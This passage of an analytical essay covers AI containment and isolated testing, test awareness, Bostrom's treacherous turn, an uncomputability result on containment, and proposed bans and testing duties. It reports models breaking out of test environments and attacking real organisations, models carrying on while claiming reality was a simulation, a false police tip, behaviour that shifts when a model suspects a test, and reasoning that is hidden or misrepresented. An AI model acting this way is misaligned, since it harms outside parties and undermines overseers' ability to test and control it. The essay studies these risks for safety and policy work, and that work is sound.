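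Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. Without a warning, the models in Kouremetis's exercises passed 41.5 percent of the time but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. A government that relied on the higher number would overestimate the models' hacking skill and overlook their dishonesty.

### Abilities that cost trust

Katja Grace, a researcher who founded AI Impacts, questions whether an added ability always makes an agent more useful. In *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, an essay on the organisation's blog, Grace (2026) points out that people often depend on one another's limitations. A promise is worth more from someone who would find it hard to break. A friend who has been kind for five years will probably stay kind, because few people can keep up a false personality for that long. Grace suggests that a very capable AI might be a less desirable accountant than a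 human if the client can be certain that the human, but not the AI, is unable to hack their accounts.

Suppose the AI saves a firm $50,000 a year but needs $20,000 of monitoring, while a weaker program saves $40,000 and needs only $5,000. The firm is $5,000 better off with the weaker program. In Lem's novel, extra intelligence made a computer useless to the generals because it lost interest in their wars. Here the AI still does the work, but its extra ability is a drawback because the owner has to pay to guard against it.

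As Grace says herself, her point applies to dealings between agents. A program that only folds proteins is no less useful if it can also lie convincingly. Even when an ability causes distrust, it doesn't always have to be removed. Banks employ people who know how to rob them, and rely on references, divided responsibilities and the threat of prison to keep them honest. An AI has no career to lose, but its owner can check its work and withhold passwords.

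A firm looking for an AI accountant that can't hack may have trouble finding one. An AI that can write and repair a firm's accounting system already has much of the skill needed to break into it, and customers keep paying for AI that programs better. The firm may have to choose between a system limited to bookkeeping and a general one that it never lets access the accounts unsupervised.

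## Testing powerful AI in isolation

A firm could more easily trust an AI accountant if it watched the system work before giving it real money. It could put a copy of its accounts on a computer with no outside connection, let the AI manage them for a month, and then check whether anything had gone missing. Isolated testing applies this idea to the most powerful systems. Developers run a system where it can do no harm, watch what it does, and release it only if it behaves well.

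Such a test might settle disagreements that argument has not, such as the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano over how a very capable system would behave. Isolation also raises the danger threshold while the test lasts. But the isolation has to hold, and the system's behaviour inside it has to be a good guide to its behaviour outside.

### Vinge's prisoner and Chalmers's simulated world

In the 1980s, long before he wrote about AI services, Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One minute for the captors would be almost two years for the prisoner. Vinge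 thought the prisoner could use those years to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free when the captors followed it.

Vinge also considered building strict rules into the machine's mind. He expected that rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

Unlike jailers, people who confine a computer program can pause it, run it slowly or restart it from a saved copy that has no memory of earlier runs, so its speed doesn't necessarily make confinement fail. The program's advice is a harder problem, because getting that advice is the reason for keeping the program.

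The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter form of confinement in a 2009 talk. dw2blog's *The leakproof singularity* (2009) lists his four rules: developers should create AI inside a simulated world, include no "red pills" (a reference to the pill in *The Matrix* that lets the hero out of a simulation), let in no information from outside, and go slowly. An AI that grew up in such a world might not know that people existed, which would make it hard for it to manipulate them.

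In a paper published the next year, Chalmers explained that a world from which nothing escaped would be safe but pointless, because an AI is useful to people only if it affects them somehow, and even watching it lets information out. Once people look in, what they see can influence them, and Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would. He still thought that imperfect isolation could help with earlier and weaker systems.

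Developers of today's language models break his rule about outside information before any test begins, because they train the models on an enormous amount of human writing, including manuals on computer security and very probably discussions of how to confine an AI. A model trained on none of this writing would be safer to observe, but it could not answer questions about useful subjects such as tax law.

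Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined confinement in more detail in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a paper on oracles. They saw the people who talk to an oracle as a weak point, since it could manipulate them through its answers even if it could not get past physical barriers. Operators might limit the form of the answers, or reset the oracle after each question so that it couldn't manipulate someone over many conversations. The three concluded that an oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

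### Temporary and permanent isolation

An oracle would stay in its box permanently, and people would use its output. Chalmers's difficulty is serious for this arrangement. Suppose a chemist wants a new protein made of 100 amino acids. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid, so specifying the design would take about 430 yes-or-no answers, and the chemist couldn't tell by reading it what the protein would do in a human body. If the operators allow only a few short answers, the oracle can't give the chemist the full design.

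A test only has to produce a decision on whether to release the system. Developers will have to read a great deal to make that decision, and what they read could mislead them, but they don't have to build or carry out anything the system proposes. Isolation that would make a product worthless can therefore still be acceptable in a test.

The test is more demanding than permanent confinement in another way, because developers must predict how the system will behave after release, in a setting it has never encountered. Hogan's engineers had to do this when they applied results from a space station to Earth. Operators of a permanent box must keep it shut indefinitely, rather than for a few weeks or months, but they never have to know what the system would do outside.

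### When the seal fails

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from isolated test environments. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, then attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models used an opening that people had left by mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the security company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were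 connected to the internet without either company knowing.

| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Treated them as part of the exercise, though it repeatedly tried to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data and deleted records at a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
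| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation and continued |
| An internal research model | Broke into a company that had nothing to do with the exercise | Stopped once it concluded that the company was real |

The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, and Anthropic began looking only because another company's test had gone wrong. Developers who haven't searched their own records can't be confident that their tests have stayed isolated.

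Anthropic runs such tests without the safeguards it puts on its released models, because it wants to find out everything the model can do. It believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Without them, isolation was almost the only protection outsiders had, and when it failed, the test became more dangerous than an ordinary release would have been.

At first, Anthropic blamed the incidents more on faulty test arrangements than on the models' behaviour. By September, after a longer investigation, it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from the same point in the record.

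Other tests were not isolated in the first place. The AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

Anthropic had also let Claude use the live internet for some of its own tests and internal work. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. The company judged the effects minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The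 police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

The cause was an incomplete instruction. Anthropic had asked the model to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had forbidden purchases and logins, among other things, but not submitting forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company took more than two months to discover what had happened. It has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

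Most of these mistakes look fixable. Anthropic believes the four hacking incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It has since added monitors that stop a run if a model probes the boundary or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and set stricter requirements for outside partners. None of the failures shows that Vinge was right to think isolation is impossible.

But developers run so many tests that even rare failures matter. The three incidents in Anthropic's first account came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Biologists have far more experience with containment and still have accidents. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England, probably through damaged drains. The harm from each failure will also grow with the system's abilities. Containment that fails once a year might be tolerable for a model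 that can guess weak passwords, but not for one that can take over a well-protected network.

### Test awareness

Even perfect isolation wouldn't make the test results reliable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI that has goals its developers would reject and is intelligent enough to understand its situation. It could pursue those goals much better after its release, so it would have a reason to behave well until then. It would show what it wanted only when the developers could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this change in behavior the "treacherous turn".

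If he is right, good test results become ambiguous as systems improve. A new model that passes more tests than the last one may have better goals, or it may have the same goals and a better understanding of what testers want to see. Susan Calvin had this problem with a single robot in Asimov's story, but she knew it was hiding, and the testers of a new model may not know whether it is.

For Bostrom's argument to apply, a system must have a goal beyond the test, recognise that it is being tested and behave well throughout. Of these conditions, researchers have measured recognition most directly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models records of both tests and ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people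 and 50 percent for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then.

Recognition is a problem because models sometimes behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Upstox, an Indian financial news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was in a test and generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected that it was. Anthropic called this a "moderate effect" and argued that it could still learn about the important problems because it had improved its tests, examined the model's internal workings and observed the model in pilot use.

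Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which placed the model in extreme situations, including one involving an attempted murder. Willison quotes the company's explanation that the model often said the scenarios were tests, and probably recognised them even when it did not say so. Counting such remarks therefore gives only a minimum figure for how often the model recognised a test.

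None of these results shows that a model has a secret aim. A model may behave better in tests because the tests resemble the exercises in which its developers rewarded good behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about it. That judgment is a reasonable reply to Bostrom for present models, but it will be harder to defend for stronger ones, because a model that can hide its goals might also be able to hide its skill at deception.

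Test awareness can also make behaviour worse. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that models could complete only by going outside its limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. Whenever the models did serious harm, they had first said that at least part of their surroundings was fake.

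They were correct that nothing was real, which might seem to excuse them, since shooting someone in a video game isn't murder. But Mythos 5 had made the same claim while it was harming real systems. Anthropic then replayed parts of that incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Its stated belief that nothing was real seems to have had little effect on its actions.

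Isolation may contribute to an AI mistaking reality for a simulation. Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated settings and suspects that this biases them towards concluding they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. An AI developed entirely in Chalmers's sealed world might have an even stronger bias, and could leave that world having learned that its actions never hurt anyone.

Developers could make tests more realistic, but realistic tests are often less safe. The most realistic way to test an agent that uses the internet is to give it internet access, which the AI Security Institute and Anthropic have now restricted. Their new tests will endanger fewer outsiders, but models may recognise them more easily. Developers can reduce this conflict by basing simulations on records of real work. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test, without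 relying on what it writes.

### How much a pass is worth

The effect of test awareness is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that developers build 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous, and release every system that passes a test. Safe systems always pass. Before the test, the chance that any one system is dangerous is 10 percent. The chance after a pass depends on how many of the dangerous systems also pass:

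| Dangerous systems that pass | All systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 900 | 0% |
| 20 of 100 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 50 of 100 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 90 of 100 | 990 | 9.1% |
| 100 of 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

If *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *q* is the share of dangerous systems that pass, and every safe system passes, the chance of danger after a pass is *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*). When only 20 percent of dangerous systems pass, a pass lowers the risk from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If systems' awareness of being tested raises that share to 90 percent, a pass lowers the risk only to about 9 percent, although the test report would look the same.

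Running more tests may or may not reduce the risk. Suppose that a dangerous system has a 90 percent chance of passing each test, independently of the others. Only about 35 percent of dangerous systems would pass ten in a row, and the risk after ten passes would be 3.7 percent. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 dangerous systems can recognise any test and pass it, while the other ten always fail. The first test catches those ten, the next nine catch none, and the risk stays at 9.1 percent however many tests follow.

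To estimate *q*, developers need systems that they already know to be dangerous. Anthropic had one, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat. It put this version and eight ordinary models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The ordinary models never carried out the attack, while the cheating version did so in 38 percent of runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the cheating version 62 percent of the time, but ten independent runs would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time.

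This is encouraging evidence that repeated tests can catch a model that cheats whenever it gets the chance. However, the experiment doesn't give a value of *q* for the kind of system that worries Bostrom, because nobody had trained the cheating model to look innocent. Researchers can train a model to hide a fault and see whether testers find it, but a real system might hide its faults in a way the researchers hadn't thought of.

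### What mathematics rules out

Tests cover only the situations that developers try. Developers would learn more by examining the program itself and proving that it could never do harm. But *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, proves that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it could do harm.

Their proof relies on a result about the halting problem that Alan Turing published in 1936. The halting problem is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program and every input.

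To see why, suppose someone had a checker that was always right. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes any program's code and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. The contrary program then runs forever if the prediction is that the program would stop, and stops if the prediction is that it would run forever. When given its own code, the contrary program does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

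Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a different checker, which can tell whether any program will ever harm people. A harmless program might, for example, search for a number with some rare property and stop if it finds one. If someone adds a second part that harms people as soon as the search stops, the combined program does harm only if the search ends. A checker that could always predict the harm could therefore always predict whether the search would stop. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every program, so the harm checker can't exist either.

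The same reasoning applies to a container that first runs a program in a simulation and releases it only if it is harmless. A program that has done no harm after a thousand hours may be harmless, or its search may be about to end.

The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure gives the right answer for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone can prove that a program that adds two numbers and stops will not search forever. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of the seL4 operating system do what their specification requires.

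A developer could also use a cautious checker, which approves a program only if it finds a proof that the program is safe. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a dangerous one if its definition of safety was right. Developers would then have a reason to design systems that are easy to prove safe, much as Aguirre recommends.

Setting a time limit also avoids the problem raised by the theorem. No general method can decide whether a program will *ever* do harm, but anyone can find out whether it does harm within a thousand hours in a particular simulation by running it for that long. A regulator could approve a system for a thousand hours and then require another test. The result would still depend on how closely the simulation resembled the world, but that is a practical problem unrelated to the theorem.

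The theorem applies to word processors as much as to superintelligence, and people use word processors without a general procedure for deciding whether every possible one is harmless. Advanced AI is harder to verify because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to people. Either problem could defeat an attempt to prove that a particular model is safe, even without Turing's result.

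### Failed and passed tests

A single failure proves that a system is dangerous only if safe systems always pass, and in real tests some safe systems fail by accident. Suppose that 5 percent of the 900 safe systems in the earlier example fail this way, which makes 45 false alarms. If the test also catches 80 of the 100 dangerous systems, a system that fails has a 64 percent chance of being dangerous. If it catches only ten, the chance is 18 percent. Both figures are well above the original 10 percent, so even a poor test gives developers a reason to stop and investigate a failure.

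Developers should be reluctant to dismiss a failure in an isolated test by arguing that the model misbehaved only because it knew the test was artificial. Mythos 5 showed that a model can also assume that a real situation is artificial. Developers can study the failure by examining the record of what the model did and what came before it, then changing one detail at a time and running the model again.

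How a developer responds to a failed test affects how much a later pass means. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20 percent chance of passing on each attempt, and the developer responds to each failure with a change that doesn't remove the danger. Within five attempts, 67 percent of dangerous systems will have passed. The risk that a system is dangerous despite passing is then about 7 percent, compared with about 2 percent if developers get only one attempt. The risk will be lower if the changes do make systems safer, but no one can tell from the pass alone whether they did. Passing a new test that the developer hasn't used to guide the changes would be better evidence.

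A pass supports a narrower conclusion than a failure does. It makes danger less likely in conditions like those of the test, and how much less depends on *q*. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality, so it had no warning from its tests of how the model would behave in one.

The tests also weren't sensitive enough to show the importance of a choice Anthropic had made during training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on the company's safety tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks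 that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

Developers can still use a pass to justify a small next step. An AI accountant that has managed a copy of the books for a month could then prepare real payments for a person to approve, and later make small payments itself. If it has an occasional fault, the firm will probably find it while the losses are small. This gradual approach is the sensible part of Chalmers's advice to go slowly, and it suits the kinds of fault developers have found so far.

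Testing works less well against a system that is waiting for a better opportunity. If such a system recognises that $500 isn't worth stealing, its honesty with $500 is little evidence of what it would do with $50 million. Before giving it that much, a firm would need some other protection, such as a bank that refuses large transfers without a second signature.

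## How governments and companies have drawn the line

A bank can limit what an untrustworthy AI does with its customers' money, but governments and AI companies have to set limits for systems that could also harm people who never chose to use them. Some politicians want to stop developers from building the most powerful systems. Anthropic has built one and restricted who may use it. The European Union lets companies build and sell powerful models but requires companies to test those models for danger.

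### Forbidding superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 71,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories. Others included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

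Stuart Russell, who also signed, says that this isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right if someone could eventually meet the conditions, but the first is hard to meet because scientists would have to agree that a system will be safe before anyone builds it. Their evidence would have to come from theory or from weaker systems, and a large minority of doubters could block a consensus for decades. The signatories could fairly answer that developers of something that might kill everyone should have to convince the doubters.

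The second condition could keep the ban in place even for a safe system, for example if people feared for their jobs. In the institute's poll of Americans, 64 percent wanted to hold off until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The 64 percent is better evidence for the institute's position than the 5 percent, from which its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because someone who wants regulation, or has no opinion about it, may still want their country to get there first.

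According to Hardin, the statement's backers want controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. They assume that the capability needed for these benefits is well below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. They disagree about superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary", while Bengio wants researchers to work out how to reach it safely. Both could sign because the statement concerns only what to do in the meantime.

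Legislators in Britain and the United States have since tried to pass such a ban. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government refused, but it is exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

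Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* two weeks after Sobel. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

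### What would count as superintelligence

A workable ban has to leave AlphaFold legal and still make clear to developers when they must stop. The obvious approach is to compare AI with people. Sanders and Casar would ban any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. They don't specify in their summary which humans they mean. If they mean the average person, the leading models of late 2026 may already qualify, in which case the bill would ban products that many people use. The bar is much higher in the institute's announcement, where a superintelligence has to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

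ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence by the danger it poses rather than by comparison with people. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage British security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that cured Alzheimer's disease would be legal however clever it was, provided that it couldn't overpower the state.

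Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat an army, and a court would have to decide how much damage is "serious". A model that can take over a well-protected network might already be able to paralyse a police force. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a narrower definition in another of Sobel's proposals. Read literally, that definition covers only a system that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upset international stability.

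The last column of this table is a matter of judgement:

| Source of the definition | What the system must be able to do | AlphaFold | A leading general model of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Sanders and Casar | Match people across a broad range of tasks, or disempower humanity | Not covered | Arguably covered |
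| ControlAI's bill | Seriously damage British security by defeating or evading the authorities | Not covered | Open to dispute |
| Kill switch amendment | Compromise national security, escape oversight and upset international stability | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Because this kind of danger is hard to measure, ControlAI's bill also restricts the steps that lead to it. Major suppliers of AI computing power would have to record who uses it and for what. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, to manipulate people into causing harm, to acquire money, or to develop weapons and other dangerous technology. This rule covers only what a model can do without meaningful human direction, so a program that helps a security expert find flaws wouldn't be covered if it couldn't attack a network by itself. Adding a button for human approval wouldn't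 exempt a model that could do the job without it.

Users would probably lose the most from the restriction on hacking. If hacking ability is largely a by-product of programming skill, as the AI Security Institute thinks, a company could hardly build a much better programming assistant without risking prosecution. A company accused of deliberately working towards superintelligence couldn't defend itself by showing that it had meant to produce benefits. But the bill requires ministers to explain why their rules restrict no more than is needed to address the threat, so its effect would depend largely on how they wrote those rules.

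The bill would also ban AI systems from doing AI research largely by themselves, with sentences of up to life in prison for the people responsible. Researchers could still use AI if a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage. The ban would slow the race towards superintelligence, but also the safety research that Christiano and DeepMind hope to hand to AI, since it makes no exception for such research.

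### Measuring computing power or ability

The main advantage of a limit on computing power, such as Aguirre's 10<sup>27</sup> operations, is that a regulator can count chips before training starts. A regulator can test a model's hacking skill only after someone has built a model that may have it. The main drawback of the limit is that it treats all uses alike. If a weather model and a hacking model each needed 10<sup>28</sup> operations, the limit would stop both. It would also allow a virology model that needed only 10<sup>24</sup> operations and could help someone start an epidemic.

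A limit on abilities could allow the weather model and stop the other two, as long as tests found the dangerous skills and the models didn't hide them. Regulators can also combine the methods, using computing power to decide which models to examine and the results to decide what happens next. A badly chosen computing threshold does less harm this way, because crossing it leads to an examination rather than a ban.

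In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

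A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 over the two words. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked other developers to agree to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI therefore assumes that better safeguards can keep raising the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous.

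Perplexity is easy to measure, but it is a strange basis for comparing AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time predicted the next token better than people did, though those models could do very little useful work. A better score than a person's therefore doesn't make a model smarter than people, and researchers would need other experiments to find out which score is dangerous. Like computing power, perplexity also doesn't show whether a model is better at hacking or at poetry.

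Altman and Brockman suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is closer to what matters. But according to Constantin, they don't say where the limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

OpenAI seems worried. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports Pachocki's view that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Clark's argument implied that a company that wants to slow down should support limits that bind everyone. OpenAI now supports such limits, but without a specific number, which makes its support easy to give.

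### Restricting who may use a model

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

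Anthropic left Mythos's hacking skill intact and chose who could use it, on the assumption that the same skill is useful or dangerous depending on who has it. This gives defenders a head start only until another developer catches up, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has since matched Mythos in hacking tests.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By November the company was offering one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

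Sending a request to a weaker model is a sensible compromise, because most of the people affected will be honest and a weaker answer is better for them than none. Suppose that Fable receives a million questions about computer security, 1,000 of them from criminals. If the safeguards divert 95 percent of the criminals' questions and 5 percent of the rest, they will divert 950 questions from criminals and almost 50,000 from honest users, who will account for about 98 percent of the total diverted.

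### Keeping models inside the company

A company can also decide not to release a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates about this at the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

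The employees' reasons are mostly about control. Models have become better at cheating to earn rewards in training. The most advanced ones sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning, which makes monitors that read it less useful. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will be able to trick them.

If companies kept such models for themselves, the public could still benefit from the models' work. Some people want the companies to sell what the models produce in fields such as science and mathematics without giving customers the models. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis reached the public this way, from a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released. This would work less well for advice on a company merger, because customers can't check it as they can a proof.

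An Anthropic spokesperson gave Mills the main objection to withholding models from the public: "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding a model prevents criminals from using it but doesn't stop it from misbehaving. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. An internal model may also work on the company's own code and help train its successor, which are among the most dangerous jobs to give a system with bad goals. Anthropic says it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI says it has adopted new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

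The British government is worried about this use of AI inside companies. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that the institute has evidence that companies are developing models faster by using AI. It believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would do nothing about this.

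Outsiders also find it harder to examine a model that only its developer uses. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of those details might help an attacker, but keeping them secret makes it harder to tell whether the company's precautions are good enough.

### Duties to test

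The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations could cause serious harm on a large scale. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

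The Act is based on the assumption that people can use powerful models safely if someone finds and reduces the dangers. It requires evaluation but has no general rule that developers must do this in an isolated environment. That omission matters more after the 2026 escapes from test environments. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

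The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to manage risks that arise during development.

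A company whose model broke into other people's systems could argue that it had intended to run a simulation, and so never carried out a real-world test. A court might accept this argument, even though the people whose systems were broken into would not. If it did, European law would be weakest at the stage when developers switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do.

Federal testing of AI models in the United States has been voluntary. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a government institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could suggest improvements but not block a release.

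In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and to hand over their code and the model itself on request. A company that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would leave open how far developers had to isolate their own tests. Congress hasn't passed it, and Cappelletti reports that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

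In Britain, the AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. Its new restriction on internet access is its own practice and doesn't bind the companies. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies. He hopes for an international agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute warns that today's safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems.

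Under ControlAI's bill, government inspectors could test a system without its developer watching, and could forbid the developer to keep the test questions or the detailed results. This is useful because it would stop a developer from adjusting a model until it passed, although the model could still recognise a test. The bill doesn't require isolation, but a regulator that wanted it could have an independent engineer confirm that the machines were disconnected before each dangerous test. This check might have caught the mistake in Anthropic's exercises.

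### The case against strict limits

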